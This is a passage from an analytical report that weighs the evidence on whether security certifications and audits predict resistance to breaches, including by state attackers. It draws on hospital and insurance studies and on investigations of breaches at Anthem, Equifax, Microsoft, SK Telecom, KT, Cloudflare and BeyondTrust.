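Some of the study's claims are more favourable to audits, but the evidence for them is weak. Westland writes that auditors had found controls ineffective in 100 per cent of card fraud breaches and about 33 per cent of insider breaches. These numbers match his regression coefficients, 0.995 and 0.321, which are not shares of cases. The insider coefficient could easily be due to chance. The card fraud coefficient is statistically significant, but the whole breach database contained only 12 card frauds.

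Westland also projects that an adverse audit finding makes breaches about 8.5 per cent more frequent, but this estimate isn't statistically significant either (t = 1.46). The model used for it explains 0.66 per cent of the variation, which Westland reports as "around 2/3". In the regression results, effective controls are associated with a shorter time between breaches, but Westland summarises them as showing a longer time.

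The study is stronger evidence that these audits are a poor guide to hacking risk than that they help reduce it. But the audits concern financial reporting, and an auditor checking how a company records its revenue has little reason to examine its research servers. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits assess security directly, so they could be more useful.

### Hospitals that attested and hospitals that bought tools

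The best-designed of these comparisons is favourable. US hospitals could attest, or formally declare, that they had reached "meaningful use" of electronic health records. The scheme mainly encouraged hospitals to adopt such records, but it also asked them to protect the data. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that attested with hospitals that did not but had seemed about as likely to, then compared how breaches changed in the two groups. Matching removes much of the problem of size, and comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one always having been more careful.

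Hospitals that attested to the first stage had fewer external breaches in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. The rise may have come from staff struggling with new systems, or from better records revealing mistakes that had previously gone unnoticed. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

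The study is reasonable evidence that even a broad scheme with a security component can reduce some ordinary breaches. Its result on insiders is less encouraging for an outsider worried about state attackers, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee who already has access. But malicious insider breaches are uncommon and hard to detect, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

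An earlier study by the same researchers, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), was less favourable. It used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and security affected each other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered the hospitals' perception of their own compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. Mature hospitals may already have done most of what the rules require, in which case complying changes little. If so, outsiders would learn least from certificates about the organisations most likely to withstand a state attacker.

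*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied security products instead of compliance. The researchers followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, counted how many of about ten kinds of security technology each one used, and matched the counts to 938 breaches. At the start of the period, hospitals that used more kinds were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and there were weak signs that the gap then widened.

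Angst and colleagues suspected that some hospitals had adopted technology "symbolically", to satisfy regulators and the public, while others had worked it into their daily routines. They couldn't observe this directly, so they used a statistical model that grouped hospitals by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The risk stayed fairly flat after 2006 in one group but climbed steeply in the other, where it was an estimated 38 percentage points higher by 2013. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals in the data had a breach that year, so the high-risk group must have been small.

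The researchers called the high-risk group symbolic adopters because its members tended to have traits that theory associates with superficial adoption, such as being small or run for profit. But the model formed the groups from breach histories, so the symbolic group had more breaches partly because of how the groups were defined. A small hospital with bad security for some other reason would look the same.

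The idea of symbolic adoption still fits what is known about audits. An auditor can confirm that a hospital has an intrusion detection system and a policy for using it, but will find it harder to tell whether anyone responds sensibly when the system raises an alarm at night.

Several things could explain why hospitals with more security tools had more breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about advanced security may attract hackers, or that buying a lot of it may be a sign of valuable data. To test whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy tools, they also compared each with the other in earlier and later years, and the results hardly changed. Hospitals with more tools could also have noticed more of their breaches, since one of the tools counted detects intrusions.

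The number of breaches also depends on how researchers count them. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most share a patient index. They counted 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in a 2014 study using the same databases.

### The breach rates that HITRUST publishes

HITRUST sells its certification, so it has an interest in showing that the certification works. To its credit, it requires specific controls, reviews every assessment centrally before issuing a certificate, and publishes a breach rate. According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62 per cent of certified environments reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.41 per cent in 2024 and 99.36 per cent in both 2022 and 2023.

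HITRUST contrasts this with surveys in which more than 40 per cent of organisations had experienced a breach. A summary from HITRUST (2026) attributes that figure to a 2024 survey by the insurer Munich Re. HITRUST's own figure is for a single year and covers only breaches that certified organisations reported in the certified environment, so an intrusion through an office network outside it would not count. The Munich Re survey covered organisations of all kinds and breaches anywhere in the company. When HITRUST (2025) announced its previous report, it applied the 99.41 per cent figure to certified "organizations", which is a broader claim than one about environments.

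Breach rates vary greatly depending on what people count. The rates below for hospitals and listed companies are each study's number of breaches divided by the number of organisations and by the number of years.

| Group | What counts | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| UK small businesses, from a 2026 government announcement | Any breach or attack in the past year | Half |
| Organisations in the Munich Re survey | Having experienced a breach | More than 40% |
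| US hospitals, 2005–2013 (Angst and colleagues) | A public breach at the hospital or its chain | About 2% a year |
| US listed companies, 2005–2015 (Westland) | A major public breach | About 0.6% a year |
| HITRUST-certified environments, 2025 | A reported breach in the certified environment | 0.38% |

By this kind of count, more than 99 per cent of ordinary listed companies were "breach-free" each year without a HITRUST certificate. Westland's data are older, and breaches have probably become more common since, so HITRUST's clients may well be doing better than comparable companies today. Testing this would require comparing them with uncertified organisations of similar size and industry, using the same definition of a breach.

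HITRUST also says that, by its own review, none of the 50 largest health data breaches on a US government list for 2025 occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how many health organisations of that size are certified, which HITRUST doesn't say alongside the claim. If certificates made no difference and 2 per cent of the organisations at risk held one, there would be a 36 per cent chance of finding none among the 50. If 10 per cent held one, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent.

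HITRUST's certificate might help against more capable attackers, because HITRUST says its requirements address every "mitigable" attack technique published by MITRE. MITRE is a US nonprofit that catalogues the methods of real attackers, including state groups. This is a good way to choose controls, but "mitigable" excludes techniques that no preventive control stops, and a requirement that addresses a technique may stop clumsy uses of it but not careful ones.

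### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK certification scheme built on five basic technical controls. According to the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, organisations that hold the certificate are 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than those without it. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification.

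In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, the responsible UK minister cited the figure and said the government "can now prove" that the scheme works. She also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In a 2026 announcement, the government again described 92 per cent fewer claims as proof. The government promotes the scheme and the insurer's business depends on it, so neither is neutral.

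On the day of the speech the government published an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). CyberSmart, a vendor in this market, reports in its blog post *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) that the evaluation cites the NCSC's 2023 annual review for a smaller reduction, of 80 per cent. Eighty per cent of the certified organisations surveyed also agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a "common, unsophisticated cyberattack", though this figure reflects their opinion rather than measured costs.

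A 92 per cent reduction means uncertified policyholders are about twelve times as likely to claim, and selection would have to be very strong to explain all of that. The controls are also a plausible cause, because installing updates and restricting access to accounts block many of the automated attacks that lead to claims.

Selection probably explains part of the gap. Just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5 million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those organisations have probably taken more interest in security than a typical one. Several British banks have agreed with the NCSC to encourage certification in their supply chains. If large customers begin to require it, less careful suppliers will join and the gap should narrow.

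The kind of insurance may also affect how often companies claim. A company that buys its own cyber policy may do so because it expects to need it, and it knows that it can claim, whereas one that received free cover with a certificate may forget that it has any. Nobody outside the insurer can tell how much these differences contribute without the number of policies and claims in each group and the sizes of the companies.

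*Cyber Essentials scheme*, the UK government page that presents the evaluation, describes the scheme's purpose as protecting organisations against "the most common cyber attacks". The scheme doesn't claim to stop state attackers. The insurance figure is decent evidence that it protects against common attacks, but insurance claims are a poor way to detect espionage because a company claims only for a loss it has noticed, such as locked files or a stolen payment.

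### State intrusions in breach records

None of these comparisons separates state attackers from criminals. Westland has a category for hacking and malware, and Kwon and Johnson have one for external breaches, but neither category distinguishes intelligence services from amateur hackers. HITRUST publishes a single rate, and the UK figure covers insurance claims of every kind.

State intrusions are also less likely to appear in breach records. Westland cites industry estimates that only 3 to 30 per cent of breaches become public, and adds that the best hackers often work for states and may never be detected. RAND's interviewees said much the same about the most advanced state operations.

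Westland's study and the one by Angst and colleagues both relied on a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit. The Clearinghouse now builds the database from notices that organisations must file by law. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 36 states that require a report to an agency, and only 21 that make such reports public. These laws mostly cover personal information. If a spy copies a jet engine design or an AI model's weights but no customer records, the victim may not have to report the theft even if it discovers it.

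The total number of breaches would hardly differ whether certification had a large effect on state attackers or none. Suppose uncertified companies suffer 100 known breaches, 98 by criminals and 2 by states, and an equal number of similar certified companies suffer half as many criminal breaches. The certified companies would have 51 breaches if certification does nothing against states, and 50 if it also halves state breaches. Researchers could not tell these results apart in any real study, so even a well-measured reduction in total breaches would not show whether certification works against states.

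Researchers could in principle count state intrusions separately, but they would need a lot of data. Suppose states break into 2 in every 1,000 uncertified companies each year and 1 in every 1,000 certified ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a study would need about 23,500 companies in each group for a year, even if every intrusion became known. That is roughly as much data as Angst and colleagues had for all their hospitals over nine years. If only one intrusion in ten became known, the study would need ten times as many companies.

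## What official investigations found at certified organisations

Breach statistics seldom show why an organisation's audits did not prevent the breach. After a few very large breaches, public bodies obtained internal documents, questioned staff and published their findings. For certified organisations, readers can compare these findings with what the auditors had examined.

These cases cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because governments investigate only breaches that are discovered and do great harm, and most companies large enough to suffer one hold some certificate anyway. The cases are useful for understanding how a certified company can still be open to intruders.

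### The system that Anthem's certificate left out

WellPoint, a US health insurer later renamed Anthem, announced in September 2013 that it had HITRUST certification, according to G5 Cyber Security's *Did Anthem's Security 'Certification' Have Value?* WellPoint's plans and subsidiaries served more than 100 million people, and HealthTech reported that it was the largest company HITRUST had recognised under its 2013 criteria. Becker's Hospital Review quoted the company's head of information security as saying the programme gave it "a level of assurance" that it was managing information risk appropriately.

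In February 2015 Anthem disclosed that intruders had accessed the records of nearly 79 million people. The records included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and healthcare identification numbers, according to the law firm Hunton.

Anthem told its corporate clients that hackers had roamed its computers for seven weeks before a database administrator noticed them on 27 January 2015 (Wall, 2015, *Anthem's IT System Had Cracks Before Hack*). Federal regulators later concluded that the intrusion probably began in February 2014, about 11 months before it was noticed and about five months after the company announced its certification.

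Insurance regulators from several US states traced the intrusion at Anthem to a phishing email that someone at a subsidiary had opened. They concluded, though not with certainty, that the attacker was acting for a foreign government, which they did not name. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group based in China, but did not allege that the Chinese government had directed them. The attribution to a government therefore rests mainly on the regulators' judgement.

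The certificate drew attention again in October 2018, when Anthem agreed to pay federal regulators $16 million. SecurityWeek wrote that the certificate's timing raised questions about whether compliance audits work. HITRUST replied that Anthem was certified but had no breach in any system or area the certification covered. A HITRUST certificate can cover one system or several, and the certification report lists which.

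HITRUST had a reputation to protect, but its explanation is plausible because companies often certify only part of their business. If the explanation is right, Anthem's breach is no evidence that the certified controls failed, and it would not have counted in the breach rate that HITRUST now publishes. The breach still matters to anyone who relied on the certificate, because the certification did not cover the system that held the records of 79 million people, although the announcement and news reports referred to the company as a whole.

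According to Wall, Anthem employed 200 people to protect its technology and spent $50 million a year on the work. An outsider who knew about the budget and the certificate in 2014 would have had reason for confidence, but neither concerned the system that the intruders were about to enter.

### What Equifax's own tests found

Equifax, a US credit bureau, held a certificate that covered far more of the company. Its global operations had been certified to ISO 27001 since at least 2011, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019). EY CertifyPoint, a subsidiary of the accounting firm EY, certified Equifax and audited it every year. According to a Cloud Security Alliance blog post, Equifax also held a Type 2 SOC 2 report and a PCI DSS certification at the time.

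On 8 March 2017 Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, software that ran a website where US consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. A fix was available. The company's rule was to install such updates within 48 hours, as its former chief executive later told Congress, but staff never installed this one. Equifax scanned its systems for the flaw, but its only scanning tool checked the wrong folder and found nothing. Intruders got in on 13 May, 66 days after Equifax learned of the flaw.

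The intruders stayed in Equifax's systems for 77 days. Equifax had firewalls between the website and its other databases, but had configured them to allow such a wide range of queries that the Canadian investigators called them "glass walls". The intruders also found unencrypted usernames and passwords in a shared storage area. Equifax had let a digital certificate (a file used in encrypting traffic, not an audit certificate) expire, which kept suspicious traffic hidden. When staff renewed it on 29 July, they saw the traffic and contained the attack within a day.

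The House Oversight Committee (2018) put the number of people affected by the Equifax breach at 148 million. In February 2020 the US Department of Justice announced charges against four members of the Chinese military. China's government denied involvement, and an indictment is only an accusation. If the accusation is correct, a state attacker took the data of nearly half the US population through a published flaw with a free fix. An attacker at RAND's OC2 capability level could have used the same flaw.

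BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, states that EY CertifyPoint had audited and certified Equifax's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting hacks. Nobody could have found this flaw in an audit before March 2017, because it was not yet public. But Equifax had been slow to install updates for years, and several other reviewers had noticed.

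| Date | What Equifax had in hand |
|---|---|
| From 2011 or earlier | ISO 27001 certificate for its global operations |
| 2015 | Internal audit: more than 8,500 vulnerabilities with overdue updates |
| December 2015 | Penetration test: the external network does not meet its security objectives |
| January 2016 | Outside assessment: defences at several sites appear below average for the industry |
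| December 2016 | Penetration test: the situation is still inadequate, and some earlier findings recur |
| July 2017 | Follow-up report: the company has only partly fixed some high-risk flaws |

When the last of these reports arrived, the intruders were already inside.

The certifier may have reached a different conclusion from the other reviewers partly because it audited only a sample of sites. A single certificate covered sites in more than 13 countries, and the auditors visited some of them each time. They had not visited Equifax Canada's Toronto headquarters, where most of its security staff worked, since at least 2014. The penetration testers attacked the company's systems directly, so their results did not depend on a choice of sites.

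The BIIA summary points to another possible reason. EY was also Equifax's financial auditor, so it had a commercial relationship to protect. It might also have had to rely on its own subsidiary's work, because a financial auditor may rely on such certificates when it assesses a client's computer controls. None of the investigations showed that this influenced the certifier.

The Canadian regulator's ruling on the certificate set out when a company may rely on one. Equifax Canada had sent customers' data to its US parent and treated the parent's ISO 27001 certificate as proof that the data was safe. The regulator accepted that this would generally be reasonable if a suitable body issued the certificate, against a suitable standard, and nothing else indicated a problem. It had no complaint about the issuer, EY CertifyPoint, or the standard. Equifax Canada failed the third condition because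 it had seen the penetration tests and assessments, which indicated problems.

Equifax's UK subsidiary was in a similar position. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the Financial Conduct Authority fined Equifax Ltd about £11.2 million after finding that it had known of serious problems with software updates at its parent company. The subsidiaries could at least compare the certificate with other information, but a bank's customer or an investor could not, because companies rarely publish their penetration tests.

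Equifax kept some Canadian customers' card details in a database that it had left out of its annual certification under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard. Anthem had been allowed to leave a system out of its own certification, but the card industry requires PCI DSS certification to cover every system that handles card data. Equifax's certification went ahead despite the omission. An assessor who works from the company's list of systems may have no way of knowing that one is missing.

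Equifax disclosed in a 2018 filing that it had lost some of its ISO and card industry certifications because of the breach, at least temporarily, and might be unable to regain them, according to American Banker's *Equifax says it may lose access to some card data over breach*. Suspension gives companies a reason to avoid breaches, but it came too late to warn outsiders, since newspapers had reported the breach months earlier.

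### The signing key that Microsoft stopped replacing

In 2023 intruders read the email of senior US officials through a flaw in Microsoft's cloud services. On 5 July, less than two weeks after Microsoft shut them out, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Information Security Management Standards* listed Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, and Azure Active Directory, which identified those organisations' users, among the services in scope. Microsoft also had SOC 2 reports on its Azure cloud business, including a *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* for April 2021 to March 2022 and another report for October 2022 to September 2023. In the later report, the section on controls and the auditor's tests takes up almost 300 pages.

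The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, drew on interviews with 20 organisations and on Microsoft's own submissions for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

A cloud service issues a token at each sign-in and signs it with a secret key to prevent forgery. An intruder who steals one token gets one person's access for a while, but with the signing key they can make tokens for any account that accepts that key.

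The intruders had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A consumer key should not have given access to a government department's email, but Exchange Online accepted it because Microsoft had not updated its token-checking software to tell consumer and business keys apart.

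The key and this flaw let the intruders open essentially any Exchange Online account. They broke into accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion could have begun earlier because Microsoft's logs went back only 30 days.

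The State Department noticed the theft a month later, through an alert that its own security team had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft had not detected the theft itself. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders got the key, but still did not know how they had done it when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

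Microsoft describes the group, which it calls Storm-0558, as based in China and using methods consistent with espionage. The Board described it as affiliated with the Chinese government. The FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, judged the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state attacker. The attribution is stronger than in the Anthem case, and the attacker had skills that few criminals have, particularly with the identity systems of large companies.

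Despite that, the Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It based this partly on interviews with the other large US cloud providers. Each of the following practices was already in use at one or more of them.

| Practice | What the Board found at Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Recording each token issued, so that the service can reject forgeries | Accepted a token it had not issued |
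| Replacing keys often and automatically | Stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 |
| Giving each customer a separate key | Used one key for all consumers and, because of the flaw, organisations |
| Tying each token to one request or session | Used tokens that worked for whoever held them |
| Storing keys in isolated systems | Did not protect its consumer keys well enough |

The Board judged that each of these measures would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. None requires technology that only governments have. According to the Board, the other providers strengthened their identity systems in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 state campaign against Google and other companies. Google later linked that campaign to the group behind this intrusion.

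It is harder to establish at Microsoft than at Equifax whether auditors had examined the measures that failed. The ISO 27001 list included Exchange Online, which wrongly accepted the consumer key. The key belonged to the consumer identity system, which Microsoft ran separately from Azure Active Directory. The SOC 2 reports named Azure, another business product and the data centres as their subject, so they did not mainly concern Exchange Online.

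The 2013 edition of ISO 27001 did cover the use, protection and lifetime of cryptographic keys, in a control in its annex. An auditor who asked when Microsoft had last replaced a consumer key would have learned that it had stopped replacing them, since audits answer factual questions like this well. But Microsoft had automated the replacement of its business keys, and an auditor who asked only about those would have found no problem with the control.

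The token flaw arose from the way several pieces of software interacted, and Microsoft did not know about it. An auditor who checks settings and approvals has almost no chance of finding such a flaw, and even a specialist would have to think of testing the software with the wrong type of key to find it.

The Board also described an earlier intrusion, which resembles the session token theft in the invented example of a company database. In 2020 Microsoft acquired Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After Microsoft gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, the group copied an authentication token and used it to enter as that employee. Microsoft suspects a connection with the theft of the key but has produced no specific evidence of one. The intrusion took place between April and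 August 2021, within the period covered by the first SOC 2 report, though that report concerned Azure and not every laptop on the corporate network.

For government customers, Microsoft also had to meet federal security requirements, which are stricter than SOC 2. The Board found that even these did not consistently require sound practice. It recommended that the government update FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services, and hold special reviews of approved services after especially serious incidents. It also asked the bodies that write digital identity standards to revise them for "a threat model of advanced nation-state attackers". In effect, those standards would then specify the attacker, which the Trust Services Criteria do not.

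Another of its recommendations is that CISA check each year which of the practices the major cloud providers have adopted and publish the answers, including any refusal to reply. This would give outsiders more useful information than a certificate does. A customer could learn, for example, whether a provider replaces its keys automatically, rather than only that an auditor was satisfied with its controls overall.

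### SK Telecom's four-year intrusion

In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, reported the theft of customers' SIM card data. The evidence about its certificate is weaker than for the other companies. TelecomLead's *10 strategic moves by SK Telecom to rebuild trust after cybersecurity breach* describes a plan to expand the company's ISMS-P certification to all systems and infrastructure. SK Telecom must already have held a narrower certificate, but the plan does not show whether that certificate covered the servers the intruders reached.

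A joint team of government and private investigators published its final results on the SK Telecom breach on 4 July 2025. It checked all 42,605 of the company's servers and found 33 types of malicious code on 28 of them, according to a Yonhap report carried by LatestLY. The intrusion had begun nearly four years earlier. Lee (2025), in *South Korea faults SK Telecom in historic breach, orders security overhaul*, reports that the hackers used login details the company had stored as plain text, and that the science ministry also blamed missed alerts and a poor response.

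The intruders reached SK Telecom's home subscriber server, which the network uses to check that a phone belongs to a paying customer. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025), the company had stored the authentication keys there without encryption, although the industry's international association recommends encrypting them and both of SK Telecom's main rivals did so. Someone who has those keys may be able to clone a customer's SIM. MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025) reports that 9.82 gigabytes of data leaked, including nearly 27 million records that identify individual subscribers.

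SK Telecom missed a chance to stop the breach in February 2022, when one of its servers restarted abnormally and the company dealt with the matter internally without telling the authorities. The investigators saw the restart as a missed warning because they already knew about the infection. An auditor who saw only the incident log might have considered the response well documented.

An ordinary audit would have struggled to find the malicious code because only about one server in 1,500 was infected. An auditor who picked 25 servers at random, and could recognise the code on sight, would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of including an infected one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have had to examine about 4,300. The investigators found all 28 infected servers because they checked every server and knew what they were looking for. No certification scheme would pay for such a search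 in normal times.

The published findings do not name a government. Four years of access to a telecoms network would be consistent with an intelligence service, and the subscriber records would interest one, but the Yonhap report calls the attack "unidentified". The case is therefore good evidence about the security of a certified operator, though the attacker may not have been a state.

TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* reports that, after the breach, SK Telecom had lost more than 800,000 mobile customers by early July and committed $514 million to regaining their trust. In its plan, SK Telecom lists certification alongside a "red team", a group of staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. This combination is sensible because the red team can look for attack routes that an ISMS-P auditor does not.

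### Korea's changes to ISMS-P

The Korean government runs ISMS-P, so breaches at certified companies embarrassed it as well as the companies. After further large breaches, the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), joined the science ministry in announcing an overhaul in December 2025. They planned to make certification compulsory for major systems that handle personal data and to apply stricter criteria to telecoms operators and large online platforms. They also wanted to do more technical testing on site, hold special audits after a breach, and cancel certificates when an auditor finds serious faults.

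These changes address several weaknesses of commercial audits, particularly their reliance on documents. But making certification compulsory would make a certificate less informative, just as customer demand has made SOC 2 reports less informative, unless some operators fail the stricter audits.

The breach at a second operator, KT, showed how much the scope of a certificate matters. From October 2024 to September 2025, hackers repeatedly connected to KT's network using credentials copied from its femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in homes and offices. They took identifying data on 16,647 subscribers and charged about 240 million won to 368 of them. The PIPC (2026) fined KT nearly 54 billion won and blamed a lack of basic access controls; for example, credentials stayed valid for ten years.

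KT's ISMS-P certificate covered only some of its IT services. The PIPC recommended adding the telecoms network, which the hackers had entered, so the certificate evidently had not covered it. The fraud suggests that the hackers were criminals, and the PIPC did not attribute it to a state.

Its investigators also found malicious software on 38 servers in KT's IT service network. KT had known about infected servers since March 2024 but had not reported them. It deleted logs from ten servers in April 2025, while authorities were checking whether the SK Telecom breach extended to other operators. Without network logs, the PIPC could not determine what the intruders had done on the 38 servers.

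A certification audit is unlikely to reveal a breach that the company is hiding, because the auditor depends on records the company supplies. KT misled even a regulator that could fine it. The PIPC discovered the deletion through digital forensics, which is not part of an ordinary certification audit. It now wants criminal penalties for destroying evidence before an investigation begins, rewards for whistleblowers, and the power to order companies to preserve evidence after an incident. If these measures become law, they may improve the accuracy of certificates more than another list of controls would, because people would take a greater risk by producing false records.

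### SolarWinds and public statements about security

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, alleging that the software company had deceived investors about its security. SolarWinds updates had spread malicious code that the US government attributed to Russian intelligence.

In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against the company but allowed a fraud claim over a "Security Statement" on its website. The statement described specific practices on passwords and access controls, and the SEC alleged that staff knew the company did not follow them. The judge rejected the claims based on press releases and blog posts because their general praise of the company's security was too vague for an investor to rely on.

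The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling supports the view that a company can face a fraud claim over a specific public statement about its security, even one written for customers, but it does not bind other courts.

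Under that reasoning, a company that advertises a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate runs little risk if it has the document and does not exaggerate its scope. The advertisement is specific and true, and the company has made no promise about state attackers that a court could find false.

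## What breached companies reported themselves

Few breaches lead to a public investigation. For the rest, outsiders rely mostly on what the victim discloses, voluntarily or because the law requires it, plus whatever journalists and customers add. Cloudflare, Microsoft, BeyondTrust and F5 have each described an intrusion that the company or a government blamed on a state. Their accounts are less detailed than the official findings on Equifax, but Cloudflare's covers an attack that mostly failed, which investigators seldom study.

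### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In October 2023 an intruder at Okta, which handles sign-ins for Cloudflare's staff, obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, a post on the company's blog by Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, reported that real-time detection and a prompt response had contained the attack.

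Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of leaked credentials but missed four: an access token and three service accounts, which are accounts used by programs instead of people. Staff wrongly believed these four were no longer in use. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what happened next.

On 14 November an intruder began trying the credentials. They could not get into Cloudflare's Okta system or its dashboard, but the next day they used the token and one of the accounts to get into the internal wiki and bug database. They searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about bypassing multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's.

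On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a server remotely. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and packaged 76 of them for download. The company could not confirm that the 76 left its systems but decided to treat them as stolen. On 23 November the intruder added the service account to a group of administrators. An automated alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The intruder's last known activity was the following morning, ten days after the first attempt.

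Cloudflare believes the attacker was a state that wanted lasting access to its global network. It bases this on work with industry and government colleagues, and names no country. If it is right, a state attacker spent more than a week inside the company without getting that access. The attacker tried to reach the systems for building and releasing software, among others, and failed each time. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and the physical security keys staff need to sign in. CrowdStrike, a security firm Cloudflare brought in, found no activity that the company had missed.

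Cloudflare may also have been lucky. The post describes no alert when the intruder created the false account or installed Sliver, so an intruder who had left the administrators' group alone might have stayed longer. Cloudflare also did far more afterwards than most companies would. It changed more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and replaced the equipment in an unopened data centre in Brazil even though the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it.

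Prince and colleagues do not mention any certificate. Replacing leaked credentials is an ordinary control that an auditor could test, but a sample would probably have missed the four that were not replaced. If 5,000 credentials leaked, a random sample of 25 would have had a 2 per cent chance of including any of those four. SOC 2's access criterion, CC6.1, does not require the physical security keys that helped to stop the intruder.

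### A test account at Microsoft

Microsoft's email breach began the same month with a much simpler method, a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) reported that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which it identifies as Russian state-sponsored, got into an old test account this way in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the group on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks later.

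By then Midnight Blizzard had read the email of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff, and had taken messages and attached documents. At first the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft stressed that the group had reached only a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts. Microsoft later revealed that the group had also got into internal systems and source code, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

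Microsoft (2024) acknowledged in guidance for other potential victims on 25 January that the test account had no second login factor. Alex Stamos, an executive at the rival security company SentinelOne, said that a second factor could have prevented the attack and that Microsoft was not enforcing its own policies on some systems (IT Brew's *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable* (2024)).

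Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how a test account could reach executives' email at all. The probable answer is in the guidance, which describes Midnight Blizzard as skilled at abusing OAuth applications (programs with permission to read a user's data) to move through cloud systems and collect email. A review of who has access can easily miss such a program because the permission belongs to software, not to someone on the staff list.

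Microsoft's ISO 27001 list of July 2023 included its email service and the service that identifies users. But an audit of those services mainly covers how Microsoft runs them for customers. Each customer normally decides whether its own accounts need a second factor, and here Microsoft was its own customer. The auditors may therefore have had no reason to look at the test account, though the list doesn't show whether Microsoft's internal accounts were in scope.

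### BeyondTrust's certificates and the US Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software that controls who can use powerful accounts. Its Remote Support product lets a help desk take over a user's computer from a distance, so an intruder who controls the product may be able to do the same.

In a press release, BeyondTrust (2020) had announced an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 1 report, and said they demonstrated its ability to keep customer data "safe from the most sophisticated methods of intrusion". Neither document supports that claim. A manager added that customers now had third-party attestation of the "operation" of controls under the AICPA's criteria, but a Type 1 report covers only their design.

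BeyondTrust (2023) announced a certificate under the standard's 2022 edition in September 2023. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) from A-LIGN, the certifier, dates the first certification to August 2023 and states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products or services are certified. The 2020 release, however, had called them "newly certified products".

A-LIGN's certificate covers BeyondTrust's Secure Remote Access product line and its internal corporate systems. That wording dates from June 2025, six months after the breach, but the 2020 audits also covered Secure Remote Access. *BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS Service Security Investigation* (Cashin, 2024), a notice to customers about the breach, lists Remote Support as part of that line. Remote Support, the affected product, was therefore probably in scope at the time of the breach.

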